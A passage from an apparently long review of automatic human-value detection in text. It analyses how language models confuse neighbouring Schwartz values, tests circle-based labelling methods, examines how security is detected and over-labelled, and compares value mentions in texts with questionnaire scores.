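The models recognised some values much more often than others, even though all ten were equally common in the test. Recall was 0.82 for benevolence, 0.61 for tradition and only 0.48 for universalism. Precision was 0.91 for tradition and 0.83 for universalism, so the models were usually right when they chose these two labels, but they chose them too rarely. Decision thresholds can't explain this, because each model just gave its first choice. Rarity may still play a part, since balancing the test doesn't change how often each value appeared in the models'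 earlier training data.

### Separating confusion from a favourite answer

Suppose a model often answers "benevolence" when it is unsure. It will then call many universalism texts benevolence, but it will do the same with texts about power or hedonism. To find out whether a model confuses two particular values, Chetvergov and colleagues compared its errors with a null model, which shows what the errors would look like if only such general preferences were at work. They built it separately for each model:

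1. Collect all the model's wrong answers and note the correct value of each text.
2. Shuffle the wrong answers among these texts, so that every text still has a wrong answer, but a random one.
3. Count how often each value has replaced each other value.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and compare the results with the real counts.

Shuffling the wrong answers among the texts the model got wrong doesn't change how many errors it makes on each value's texts, or how often it wrongly gives each answer. For example, an invented model makes 300 errors, 40 of them on universalism texts, and 90 of its 300 wrong answers are "benevolence". Shuffling would give about 40 × 90/300 = 12 universalism texts the answer "benevolence". If the model actually gave that answer to 30 of them, the confusion is 2.5 times as common as expected from how often the model wrongly answers "benevolence" overall.

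Adjacent values accounted for 50.9% of the 20 models' 6,153 errors, compared with 24.4% under the null model, and opposite values for 6.4%, compared with 10.8%. The models' rankings also seemed to place texts in roughly the right part of the circle. After an adjacent error, the models ranked the correct value second or third 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% after other errors. Random second and third choices would include it 22% of the time. Some of this success may come from models listing related values together, such as "universalism" after "benevolence", regardless of the text.

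### The confusions that recur

Ten values allow 90 directed confusions, counting universalism mistaken for benevolence separately from the reverse. When all the answers were pooled, 16 of these were more common than the null model predicts, after correction for the number of tests. Eight of the 16 also recurred consistently across models. The table lists the seven that Chetvergov and colleagues discuss.

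| Correct value | Model's answer | Share of the correct value's texts | Compared with the null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.15 to 3.48 times |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 2.15 to 3.48 times |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 2.15 to 3.48 times |
| Hedonism | Stimulation | 14.5% | 2.15 to 3.48 times |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 4.48 times |
| Security | Power | – | 4.28 times |
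| Achievement | Self-direction | – | 2.15 to 3.48 times |

The eighth confusion is also between 2.15 and 3.48. Six of the seven confusions in the table are between neighbouring values. The other is between achievement and self-direction, which are three steps apart.

The ratio to the null model probably understates the largest confusion. Universalism texts account for many of the wrong "benevolence" answers, and the null model treats all of these as a general preference for "benevolence". This raises the expected number of such answers, so a confusion that affects 29.5% of texts gets a lower ratio than one that affects 13.7%.

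The models confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions, labelling 18.2% of stimulation texts as hedonism and 14.5% of hedonism texts as stimulation. The confusion between universalism and benevolence was one-way, with universalism texts labelled as benevolence but only 2.9% of benevolence texts labelled as universalism. The reverse rates were also low for conformity and security (1.9%) and for tradition and conformity (2.3%).

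One-way confusion distorts the counts of values in a collection of texts more than two-way confusion does. In this test, stimulation lost about 18 of its 100 texts to hedonism and gained 15, so its total hardly changed, while universalism lost 30 to benevolence and gained only 3. Across all errors, the models overestimated the share of openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and underestimated conservation by 3.0 and self-transcendence by 1.8. The share of self-enhancement hardly changed, probably because it lost achievement texts to self-direction but gained security texts that the models labelled as power.

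The pooled rates hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B mostly erred the other way and labelled 66% of stimulation texts as hedonism. The pooled results show hedonism and stimulation confused in both directions partly because they combine models that err in opposite directions. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families.

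Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts on which at least half the models made the same mistake. In 23 of them, the models labelled universalism as benevolence, typically by treating concern for everyone as care for particular people. In the conformity texts, the models identified the safety that a rule produces but overlooked the rule itself, and in the tradition texts they mistook an inherited practice for obedience. Neighbouring values often occur together in such situations, and the models failed to identify the main one.

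### How much the test can show

The texts are unusually clear examples. Chetvergov and colleagues began with 70,649 candidates, mostly messages on sensitive topics, and labelled them with ValueLlama, a model built to measure values in text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini relabelled 43,165 of them. The two models' labels matched for only a third of these texts, and the researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring ones for each value. Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary texts, especially since the test had no option for texts that express no value.

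The labels also come from these two models. Two people judged every text. At least one of them chose the same value as the models for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. The two people agreed with each other on 62.4% (kappa 0.58), including about 13 texts where they both chose a different value from the models. However, ambiguous texts explain few of the errors. On the 611 texts where both people confirmed the label, the models' accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 70.6%, and all eight confusions remained.

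A single annotator matched the label 78.1% of the time, more often than the average model but less often than Gemma-4-26B. Models chose the labels, and Gemma may share some of their tendencies, so its higher score doesn't show that it identifies values better than people do.

A more serious problem is that the annotators had definitions of the values and the models didn't. In everyday English, benevolence is kindness towards anyone, whereas Schwartz limits it to people one is often in contact with. "Universalism" is a technical term with no such everyday meaning. A model that relied on the ordinary sense of the words would mistake universalism for benevolence but rarely the reverse, which is the largest confusion in the test. Repeating the test with definitions given to the models would show how much of this confusion comes from the names.

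### Filtering by higher-order value

More than half of the errors in this test (55.5%) crossed a border between higher-order values, as when a model took security, a conservation value, for power, a self-enhancement value. A system that first identified the higher-order value might prevent such errors. Yeste and Rosso tested this idea on the ValuesML sentences in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*

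One DeBERTa model predicts the nineteen values, and another estimates the probability that the sentence expresses any value from a given group, such as conservation. The filter then combines them:

filtered label for value *v* = predicted label for *v* × [*p*(group of *v*) ≥ threshold for the group]

The expression in square brackets is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the first model correctly labels a sentence with societal security, but the second gives conservation a probability of 0.25 and the threshold is 0.30. The bracket is then 0, so the sentence loses its correct label.

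Like the presence gate, this filter can't raise recall, so it improves F1 only if it removes enough wrong labels to make up for the correct ones it loses. Yeste and Rosso tested it with the four higher-order values and with four broader groups from Schwartz's theory, measuring macro-F1 over the values in each group.

| Group | Number of values | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4 | 0.240 | 0.235 |
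| Self-enhancement | 5 | 0.338 | 0.320 |
| Conservation | 7 | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 0.302 | 0.307 |
| Growth | 11 | 0.286 | 0.271 |
| Self-protection | 10 | 0.321 | 0.306 |
| Social focus | 10 | 0.330 | 0.326 |
| Personal focus | 9 | 0.305 | 0.287 |

Scores fell in seven of the eight groups. The losses were statistically reliable for self-enhancement, growth, self-protection and personal focus, but the small gain for self-transcendence was not. Yeste and Rosso trained each model only once, so differences of a point or two may not recur. But even though the filtered scores are the best from several combinations of models and thresholds, they don't show a clear benefit in any group.

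One reason is that the groups are hard to detect too. The best F1 was 0.50 for conservation and 0.34 for openness to change, which appears in only about 8% of sentences. The group model was also trained on the same sentences and labels as the value model, so it added little new information. Finally, a group filter can't correct confusion between values in the same group. If a model labels a universalism sentence as benevolence, the error passes the filter because both values belong to self-transcendence.

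Scoring only the sentences that pass a filter can also make the filter look more useful than it is. When Yeste and Rosso put a presence gate before the group model and scored it this way, macro-F1 for growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77 on the validation set. The gate had removed many sentences that express no value, which made the task easier. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the gate.

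### Choosing labels with the circle

The filter ignores the order of the values inside and between groups. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, used the whole circle instead, and made it a mild preference that strong evidence can override. They numbered the nineteen values in order and spaced them evenly. The distance between values *i* and *j* is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = (2/19) × min(|*i* − *j*|, 19 − |*i* − *j*|)

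which is the shorter way round the circle, scaled so that two directly opposite points would be at a distance of 1. Neighbours such as personal and societal security are 0.11 apart. The largest possible distance is 0.95, because nineteen is an odd number.

The method takes the probabilities from a trained DeBERTa model and changes only the last step, choosing the labels. Instead of comparing each probability with its threshold separately, it chooses the set of labels *S* with the highest score:

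score(*S*) = Σ *u*ᵥ + Σ *W*ᵥᵤ

The first sum runs over the values in the set and the second over all pairs of them. The term *u*ᵥ is the log-odds of the value's probability minus the log-odds of its threshold, so it is positive when the probability exceeds the threshold. *W*ᵥᵤ is a bonus of up to 0.1 for values within two steps of each other, a penalty of 0.2 for values at least eight steps apart, and zero for other pairs.

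These amounts shift the thresholds only slightly. Suppose a value has a threshold of 0.30. If the set already contains an opposite value, the log-odds must be 0.2 higher, which raises the threshold to 0.34. If the set instead contains a close neighbour with the full bonus, the threshold falls to 0.28.

Yeste and Rosso give an example of each kind of change. Annotators marked only dominance in a sentence about compromise and women's retirement age. The ordinary thresholds also assigned the sentence dependability and concern for all people, which are both far from dominance on the circle. The new method removed these two labels. For a sentence about fake advertisements that tempt consumers with discounts and holidays, the ordinary thresholds assigned only personal security. The new method added societal security and conformity to rules, which were the two correct labels.

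Such corrections were too few, or too often offset by new errors, to improve accuracy overall. The method changed the labels of about 2.5% of the test sentences. Averaged over five training runs, macro-F1 rose from 0.2934 to 0.2943, which is within the noise. Yeste and Rosso point out that their selection procedure accepted only settings that kept macro-F1 on the validation set within 1% of its best value, so the lack of a loss was to be expected.

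A measure of how well the predictions fit the circle did improve. This "geometry cost", where lower is better, adds three numbers: the share of false positives that are opposite to every correct value, the share within two steps of a correct value, and the correlation between the distance between two values and how often the model confuses them.

| Order used to choose the labels | Macro-F1 | Geometry cost |
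|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary thresholds) | 0.2934 | 0.5634 |
| Random order of the values | 0.2935 | 0.5625 |
| How often labels occur together | 0.2935 | 0.5628 |
| Schwartz circle | 0.2943 | 0.5480 |

Yeste and Rosso conclude that the true order matters, because the random order and the co-occurrence data barely changed the cost. But the cost is defined by distances on the Schwartz circle, and only the method using the true order favours values that are close on that circle, so it was likely to reduce the cost most. The comparison shows that this method works as designed, but not whether labels in real sentences follow the circle. F1 would be better evidence on that question, and it was almost the same for all three methods.

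The components of the cost are also hard to interpret. About 51% of false positives counted as opposite, although any given value has only four opposites among the other eighteen. In the Russian test, opposite values made up 6.4% of errors. The definition may explain the gap. A false positive counts as opposite if the predicted value is "opposite to every correct value", which is trivially true when a sentence has no correct value, and about half of the sentences have none.

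### Training with the circle, or describing it in a prompt

Yeste and Rosso also tried to train DeBERTa to use the circular order of the values. One version added a penalty for giving probability to values far from the correct ones on the circle. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.2958, and the same penalty with the values in random order reached 0.2949. Neither was reliably better than ordinary training, which reached 0.2934.

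Another version changed the labels. It gave values near a correct one a partial label, which declined with distance as exp(−*d*²/τ), where τ controls how far the label spreads. Macro-F1 fell to 0.165, probably because the labels spread too far. Even with the smallest τ that Yeste and Rosso tried, 0.1, an immediate neighbour gets a label of 0.90 and a value two steps away gets 0.64. A sentence about national defence would teach the model that personal security and tradition are almost certainly present as well.

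Describing the circle in a prompt didn't help either. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.243 when the prompt defined the nineteen values and 0.240 when it also described the circle and which values conflict. The average number of labels per sentence rose from 1.07 to 1.50, perhaps because the model added neighbouring values, which are compatible in the circle.

### Why sentences need not follow the circle

The Schwartz circle describes which values people tend to prioritise together. A method that rewards adjacent labels assumes that a sentence expressing one value is more likely to express a neighbouring one. That assumption can be false even when people's priorities follow the circle, because the values a sentence expresses also depend on its subject.

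A person who values societal security may also value tradition, but she may express the two values in separate sentences, such as one about border controls and another about a village festival. ValuesML sentences rarely have more than one label, so a method based on Schwartz's circle has few pairs of co-occurring values to predict correctly.

Because neighbouring values are similar, an annotator who has labelled a sentence with conformity to rules, for example, may see no need to add societal security. In that case, similarity makes two values easier to confuse without making them occur together more often. When only one of the two is correct, a model has to choose between them, but the bonus encourages it to predict both. In Yeste and Rosso's experiment, the share of false positives close to a correct value rose slightly, from 19.1% to 19.5%.

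Opposite values often appear in the same sentence because they conflict. "The new cameras make the station safer, but they record everyone who walks through it" concerns both societal security and the freedom to act unobserved. On Yeste and Rosso's circle, societal security is opposite tolerance, concern for nature and both forms of self-direction. Correctly labelling a sentence about whether to build a flood wall through a nature reserve would therefore incur the penalty.

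The theory might be more useful if the labels kept the distinction between attained and constrained values. In the sentence about cameras, security is attained and freedom is constrained, as one would expect of conflicting values. Yeste and Rosso merged the two labels, so their method penalises this combination as much as a sentence in which both values are attained. A method could instead penalise opposite values only when both are attained or both are constrained. That would test the theory's claim about conflict more directly, although a sentence can also praise a policy for achieving both values.

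### Weighting errors by distance

Ordinary F1 penalises all wrong labels equally. Labelling a tradition text as conformity counts as the same error as labelling it stimulation, although conformity is much closer to tradition. A distance-weighted score would multiply each error by the distance between the predicted and the correct value. This could distinguish a model that recognises roughly what a text is about from one that guesses.

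However, weighting errors by distance would give the most systematic errors the least weight. For example, suppose two hypothetical models each label 100 security texts on the ten-value circle, where neighbouring values are 0.2 apart and opposite values are 1 apart. The first mislabels 30 texts as power, which is next to security, and the second mislabels 6 as self-direction, which is opposite. Both have a weighted error of 6, though the first labels 70 texts correctly and the second 94. The first model would also attribute a concern with dominance to nearly a third of the texts about safety.

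Differences between adjacent values can still matter. Personal and societal security are adjacent, yet only societal security predicted people's views on immigration. Security and power are also adjacent, but they belong to different higher-order values. A researcher who needs only the four higher-order values can measure accuracy on those directly. In the Russian test, accuracy was 82.0% for the four higher-order values and 68.3% for the ten values.

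The distances also depend on how finely researchers divide the circle. On the ten-value circle, achievement and self-direction are three steps apart out of a possible five, a distance of 0.6. On the nineteen-value circle, achievement is only 0.32 from self-direction in action. Confusing the two would therefore count as an error about half as large, only because psychologists split other values more finely. These distances assume that neighbouring values are equally spaced, which the theory doesn't specify.

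Some distance-based measures also ignore labels that the model misses. For models that output probabilities, Yeste and Rosso calculated the total probability given to wrong values, weighted by distance, so a model that gave every value a probability of zero would have a perfect score. In their experiments, a loss designed for rare labels nearly tripled this error, from 0.13 to 0.37, while macro-F1 fell only from 0.293 to 0.283. This is probably because the loss generally raises the model's probabilities, which has little effect on macro-F1 once the thresholds have been tuned.

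A table counting how often a model predicts each value in place of each other value would show confusions that a weighted average does not show. Such a table is easy to make when the model gives one answer per text. When a sentence can have several labels, the model may add a wrong value without missing a correct one, so researchers must decide which errors count as replacements. A table for nineteen values would also need 342 counts, one for each direction of each pair, and most of the counts for a value as rare as humility would be close to zero.

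## Security: how rare it is and why models misread it

In ValuesML, the collection of news articles and manifestos, annotators marked societal security more often than any other value, and models detect it better than most other values. Annotators marked personal security about a quarter as often, but around half of the nineteen values are rarer still. The claim that security is rare and hard to learn is therefore mostly wrong for this corpus, and there is too little evidence to make it about text in general. Models still misread security, partly because its definition is so broad, and some automatic annotators label text with it far more often than others do.

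### How often security appears

The table covers three kinds of text. People labelled the ValuesML sentences, and the shares for these come from *Human Values in a Single Sentence*. Language models labelled the Russian messages from which Chetvergov and colleagues chose their test texts. Language models also labelled the story morals in *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), which are short lessons that readers in 14 languages drew from stories. The last column gives the F1 of the winning run in the ValueEval'24 competition.

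| Text | Annotator | Value | Share of texts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuesML test sentences | People | Societal security | 7.9% | 0.49 |
| ValuesML test sentences | People | Personal security | 2.4% | 0.42 |
| Russian messages | ValueLlama | Security | 23.8% | – |
| Russian messages | ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini | Security | 9.6% | – |
| Story morals written by people | GPT-4o | Security | 17.3% | – |
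| Story morals written by people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Security | 65.1% | – |

In the ValuesML training set, 9.0% of sentences express societal security and 2.0% express personal security. Across the whole corpus, a document has on average 2.4 sentences about societal security and 0.6 about personal security. Merging the two would put security in up to 10.3% of the test sentences, slightly more than power (up to 9.9%). Security would then be the most common of the ten values, unless face were counted under power.

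The shares in the other rows aren't comparable with these. Each Russian message got one main value, while a story moral could get any number, and no person checked how often security appears in either collection. Other datasets don't show how often people ordinarily mention security either. ValueNet's scenarios came from a keyword search, Epstein and colleagues deliberately added posts that might express rare values, and Value FULCRA, which is also based on Schwartz's values, labels the output of language models rather than people's writing.

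The personal security category in Touché23-ValueEval is so broad that a count would include many arguments that ValuesML annotators wouldn't label as security. An argument can also express more values than a sentence. The average value is several times more common in these arguments than in ValuesML, and security is presumably more common too.

None of these collections consists of diaries, letters or private messages. This is a serious gap, because one would expect to find personal security in such texts. According to Touché's definitions, personal security "will most likely not appear often" in the competition texts, because it applies only to individual experiences. Journalists and political parties mostly write about groups, whose safety counts as societal security under those definitions.

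The four-to-one difference in ValuesML is better explained by the genre and the rule for dividing the two labels than by people caring less about their own safety. In the 49-group questionnaire study, the two kinds of security were almost equally important to people.

### How well models detect it

Security isn't the hardest value to detect in any of the competition results that Touché lists. The winning run averaged 0.39 over the nineteen values and scored above that on both kinds of security. Two entries that averaged only 0.07 still reached 0.28 for societal security, their best score for any value, but scored 0.01 for personal security.

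Rarity can account for the whole difference between the winning run's two scores. The first two columns below show what those scores would mean for 10,000 sentences, assuming for simplicity that the run's precision and recall were equal for each value. The last column keeps the error rates for personal security but makes that value as common as societal security.

| | Societal security | Personal security | Personal security, if as common |
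|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that express the value | 790 | 242 | 790 |
| Correctly marked | 387 | 102 | 332 |
| Wrongly marked | 403 | 140 | 132 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The model wrongly marks 4.4% of the other sentences as societal security but only 1.4% as personal security. If both values were equally common, personal security would have the higher F1. The estimate is rough because it assumes equal precision and recall, which probably wasn't the case, but it provides no evidence that personal security is expressed more weakly than societal security.

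The winning run scored 0.42 for personal security and 0.63 for concern for nature. Rarity doesn't explain the gap, because the training data has 909 sentences for the first and 918 for the second. Nature has a more distinctive vocabulary, whereas a sentence about personal security may concern an illness, a burglary or a lost job. The run scored lower than both for caring, at 0.34, although caring had more training sentences (1,025).

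The prompted GPT-4o entry did worse on security than the organisers' trained BERT baseline, although its average score was slightly higher (0.25 compared with 0.24). GPT-4o scored 0.30 for societal security and 0.21 for personal security, while BERT scored 0.40 and 0.24. Without labelled sentences to learn from, GPT-4o may have missed conventions that BERT picked up from the annotators. The entry was also limited to one value per sentence, which would hurt its scores for security because security often overlaps with other values.

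The results for posts on X are harder to interpret. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the ratings of their fine-tuned GPT-4o and of individual readers were from the average human rating. For societal security, the model's average error was 0.78 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.21 for a typical reader. For personal security, the model's error was 0.40 and the reader's was 0.41, the smallest improvement over a typical reader for any of the nineteen values. The model may have learned little about personal security, or there may have been little room for improvement because few readers saw the value at all.

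### Where security ends and its neighbours begin

The security label covers a fear of burglars, a stay in hospital, a recession and an invasion. Touché's definitions for the competition limit personal security to individuals, their families and their friends. Societal security covers society as a whole and the groups within it, including broad ones such as women or parents. It also includes economic stability, such as employment and the absence of a recession, but a person's own secure income counts as personal security.

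The next table applies these definitions to invented sentences. The labels are the most probable ones, and annotators might disagree about several of them.

| Sentence | Probable label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I haven't slept properly since the break-in." | Personal security | One person's experience of danger |
| "Women avoid the underpass after dark." | Societal security | Danger to a social group |
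| "The closure will leave half the region out of work." | Societal security | Economic stability |
| "My father's heart is much stronger now." | Personal security | Health of a family member |
| "I take my father to the heart clinic every week." | Benevolence–caring | Active help for someone close |
| "Everyone must carry papers, because that is the law." | Conformity to rules | Obedience to the rule itself |
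| "Everyone must carry papers until the bombers are caught." | Societal security | The danger that the rule should prevent |
| "The general wants every police force under his command." | Dominance | Control over people |
| "Only a single command can stop the riots." | Societal security, perhaps dominance | Order as the purpose of control |
| "Refugees everywhere deserve a safe place to sleep." | Universalism–concern | Justice for people beyond one's society |

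The pairs show why security is easy to confuse with neighbouring values. Rules, control and care can all keep people safe, so the same action can express different values depending on its purpose. In the Russian test, models often labelled security texts as power and conformity texts as security. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* reports a related problem in ValuesML. For sentences about keeping order or respecting the law, the model often predicted both societal security and conformity to rules, although the annotators may have marked only one. The extra label then counts as an error, even if a reader would find it reasonable.

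The distinction between security and universalism depends on motive. According to the definitions, societal security is about preventing or ending a danger and preserving stability, whereas universalism–concern is about empathy, help and justice. The sentence "The city has opened a shelter for women who have fled violent partners" could fit either, because the shelter protects a social group from danger and also helps vulnerable people. The city's motive isn't stated, so annotators have to guess it, and a model has to learn their guesses.

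Even the line between personal and societal security isn't entirely clear. In a knowledge base written partly to help models make this distinction, Yeste and Rosso say that a sentence about keeping "families, neighbourhoods or individuals safe" is more likely to be personal. The competition's rule would make a neighbourhood's safety societal, because most neighbours are neither family nor friends. But the competition also defines personal security as safety in one's immediate environment, and a neighbourhood fits that description. A careful annotator could therefore give a sentence about street lighting either label.

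Results with the same knowledge base weakly suggest that such borders matter. Personal security was one of the five values for which DeBERTa improved most when its input included entries from the knowledge base. But random entries helped DeBERTa almost as much as relevant ones overall, so the improvement may not have come from drawing this border more accurately.

A mention of money or danger isn't enough for a label either. In one of Yeste and Rosso's test sentences, a property report states that house prices had risen by less than 1% in a year. Slow price growth is somewhat related to economic stability, but annotators gave the sentence no value. A model has to learn to distinguish reporting on the economy from presenting it as something to protect. Annotators did mark societal security in a sentence about the duties of a defence force, which include protecting the state against armed attack.

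Another difficulty is that the competition counts being healthy as part of personal security. The health item in Schwartz's older survey often lay far from the other security items, so people who value health highly don't necessarily value the rest of security. If many of the training sentences for personal security are about illness, a model could get a good F1 score and still poorly measure how much people care about safety.

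### Do people mention security only when it is threatened?

People who feel safe may have little reason to write about safety. Security is one of Schwartz's protective values, and when protection succeeds, there is often nothing to report. A night without a break-in doesn't give someone who values safety a story to tell friends, the way a good holiday does for someone who values excitement. If this is right, security may be important to many people who rarely write about it.

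The hypothesis doesn't follow from Schwartz's theory alone, because the theory covers what people pursue, not what they write. We must also assume that people write about a protective goal mainly when they have to do something about it. This seems plausible for burglary and illness, but less so for a manifesto, where a party may boast about low crime, or for a parent who reports every evening that the children got home safely.

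If the hypothesis is true, counting mentions can misrank people by how much they value security. Suppose Clara values security highly and mentions it in 10% of her messages during weeks when she feels threatened and in 1% during other weeks. David values it much less and mentions it in 4% and 0.5% of his. Clara feels threatened in two of fifty weeks and David in twenty. If they write the same number of messages every week, security appears in about 1.4% of Clara's messages and 1.9% of David's, so David seems to value it more because he felt threatened more often.

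The attained and constrained labels in ValuesML allow a first test, which is to check whether security sentences are marked as constrained more often than sentences expressing other values. The comparison is essential because news often reports things going wrong, and a high share of constrained security sentences might only reflect this.

The labels would still give an imperfect answer. A call for more police counts as attaining security even if a wave of burglaries prompted it, so the share of constrained sentences would understate how often people were responding to a threat. The definition creates the opposite bias. Touché describes societal security largely in terms of preventing, averting and ending dangers, so annotators who follow it will notice security more readily when a sentence mentions a danger, whether or not people usually write about security that way. A better test would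 have annotators record separately whether a text mentions a threat and whether it expresses concern for safety.

The most direct evidence would come from following volunteers over time, collecting their messages and having them complete the values questionnaire every few months. Some would be burgled, fall ill or lose their jobs. If the hypothesis is right, mentions of security should rise after such an event and fall again once the danger passes, while questionnaire scores change much less. If the scores rose just as sharply, the increase in mentions would reflect a real change in what the person cares about. The study should also include people who remain safe throughout. Under the hypothesis, their questionnaire scores would be a poor predictor of how often they mention security.

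The limited evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it. Security was the most common label for the Russian messages, most of which came from collections of sensitive or inappropriate texts, and for the story morals, which readers drew from plots that often involve danger. People may express concern for safety more often when they write about threatening subjects. But the labels came from language models, which may simply treat a mention of danger as a sign that the writer values security.

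### When automatic annotators find too much security

The Russian messages show how hard it is to establish that an annotator over-detects a value. Of the 43,165 texts that Chetvergov and colleagues had both models label, ValueLlama assigned 10,288 to security, more than to any other value. GPT-4.1-mini's answers for these texts were as follows:

| GPT-4.1-mini's answer | Share of ValueLlama's security texts | Approximate number |
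|---|---|---|
| Security | 40.2% | 4,136 |
| Another value | 47.4% | 4,876 |
| No value | 12.4% | 1,276 |

GPT-4.1-mini thus rejected six in ten of ValueLlama's security labels, which looks like over-detection, but by this measure those labels were still more reliable than ValueLlama's average label. GPT-4.1-mini confirmed only 33.6% of ValueLlama's labels overall and as few as 19.2% for stimulation. Only power and tradition had a higher rate of agreement than security. Keeping only the texts on which both models agreed would have raised security's share from 23.8% to 28.5%.

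Agreement was also measured only on the texts that ValueLlama labeled as security. GPT-4.1-mini may have assigned the security label to texts that ValueLlama labeled differently. If it did so for 6,152 of the remaining 32,877 texts, both models would have used the label equally often, and neither would over-detect security relative to the other. The large number of security labels may also be partly correct, since 88% of the candidate texts came from the collections of sensitive and inappropriate messages. Human labels for a random sample of these texts would show how much of the 23.8% is correct.

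The story morals provide stronger evidence of a problem. Wu and Piper gave readers summaries of 14 novels, each in 14 languages, and collected 588 morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each moral involved each of the ten values. Both models used the same prompt and definitions, but Gemini marked security almost four times as often as GPT-4o.

Gemini marked every value more often than GPT-4o did, and Wu and Piper suggest that the two models may simply apply different thresholds. If Gemini's threshold is generally lower, its odds of assigning a label (the share of morals with the label divided by the share without it) should exceed GPT-4o's by a roughly similar factor for every value. The last column of the table tests this.

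| Value | Marked by GPT-4o | Marked by Gemini | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3% | 65.1% | 8.9 |
| Self-direction | 16.2% | 42.0% | 3.7 |
| Universalism | 13.9% | 25.5% | 2.1 |
| Benevolence | 12.9% | 29.3% | 2.8 |
| Conformity | 6.8% | 24.3% | 4.4 |
| Stimulation | 5.3% | 12.6% | 2.6 |
| Achievement | 3.6% | 14.3% | 4.5 |
| Hedonism | 3.1% | 9.2% | 3.2 |
| Power | 2.7% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
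| Tradition | 1.2% | 11.1% | 10.3 |

For eight of the ten values, the odds that Gemini marks the value in a moral are two to five times the odds for GPT-4o. The exceptions are security and tradition, though the figure for tradition is unreliable because GPT-4o marked it in only about seven morals. Gemini's lower threshold for marking values in general therefore explains some of its security labels, but probably not all of them. The two models also seem to differ in what they count as security.

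The definition in the prompt allows this. It describes security as the safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and self, and gives belonging as an example. The moral of many stories is that jealousy, lies or prejudice will ruin a family, which could count as a threat to harmony in relationships. One moral that only Gemini marked is that love and the desire for freedom can have tragic consequences and that the past can still haunt people. This would count as security only under a very broad reading. Both models marked the moral that too much competition could destroy a civilisation.

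The overall agreement between the models hides this difference. They gave the same answer in 85.3% of all decisions, but on security in the morals written by people, they agreed in at most 52.2%. Even if Gemini marked every moral that GPT-4o did, it also marked another 47.8% of the morals. The highest possible kappa for security in these morals is 0.20, only slightly better than chance.

The choice of annotator also affects how much more often language models seem to express security than people do. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini write morals for the same stories, and found that these morals expressed common values such as security more often than people's did. By GPT-4o's labels, security appears in 44.9% of the morals GPT-4o wrote, 2.6 times its share in people's morals. By Gemini's labels, the difference is much smaller, with security in 73.0% of GPT-4o's morals and 65.1% of people's.

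Without human value labels, nobody can tell which annotator is more accurate. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of people's morals, compared with 4.8% for Gemini, so GPT-4o may miss security as often as Gemini labels it where it is absent. Wu and Piper caution against treating the labels as correct and use them only to compare groups of morals.

### Different causes, different remedies

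Researchers who find a low or high count of security need to know its cause before they try to correct it. More labelled examples would probably help with personal security in ValuesML, especially if they came from texts in which people write about their own lives. They would help less with societal security, which already has 4,006 training sentences. Clearer rules about law, order and the protection of vulnerable groups might help more there, as might asking annotators to mark every value they see instead of only the most obvious one.

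| Corpus | Main difficulty with security | Most likely cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValuesML, personal | Few examples | Genre, and the rule that assigns groups to societal security | Label first-person texts with the same guidelines |
| ValuesML, societal | Confusion with conformity, power and universalism | Overlapping definitions | Have several people relabel the disputed sentences |
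| Russian messages | Very frequent labels | Threatening subjects, possibly with over-detection | Have people label a random sample |
| Story morals | Annotators disagree about how common it is | A broad definition, applied differently | Repeat the labelling without "harmony" and "belonging" |
| Posts on X, personal | Low error that is hard to interpret | Probably few ratings above zero | Measure accuracy only on posts that readers rated above zero |

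Nobody has yet measured whether security is rare in private writing. To find out, a researcher would have to label a random sample of messages or diary entries, chosen without searching for dangerous subjects.

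## From values in texts to the values of a person

A value model that labelled every sentence correctly would identify the values a person writes about, but not necessarily the values they hold. Several studies have tested how closely the two match by collecting texts and questionnaire answers from the same people. Most of the correlations they found are below 0.2, and those for security are close to zero.

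### Texts and questionnaires from the same people

Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) published a list of 1,068 English words in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, assigning each word to one of the ten values. They expected people to use more words for the values they consider important. Both "safe" and "dangerous" count towards security, on the assumption that people who care about safety also mention its absence. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) applied the same dictionary to stories by psychology students in New Zealand.

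| Text | Writers | Average words per writer | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on one's values and past week | About 630 | 206 | Schwartz Value Survey |
| Facebook posts | About 750 | About 3,400 | Schwartz Value Survey |
| Two life stories | 106 | 490 | 57 portraits |
| Seven important memories | 152 | 1,999 | 57 portraits |
| Stories about four pictures | 150 | 304 | 57 portraits |

The first two sample sizes are estimates. The corpora included 767 essay writers and 1,339 Facebook users with enough text, but the tests of whole profiles used only 633 and 752 of them. The pattern of significant results suggests that the tests of single values also used these smaller samples.

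The next table gives the correlation between the text score and the questionnaire score for each value. The scores are centred in the first two columns and raw in the other three.

| Value | Essays | Facebook | Life stories | Memories | Picture stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Conformity | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Tradition | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
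| Benevolence | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Universalism | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| Self-direction | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Stimulation | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
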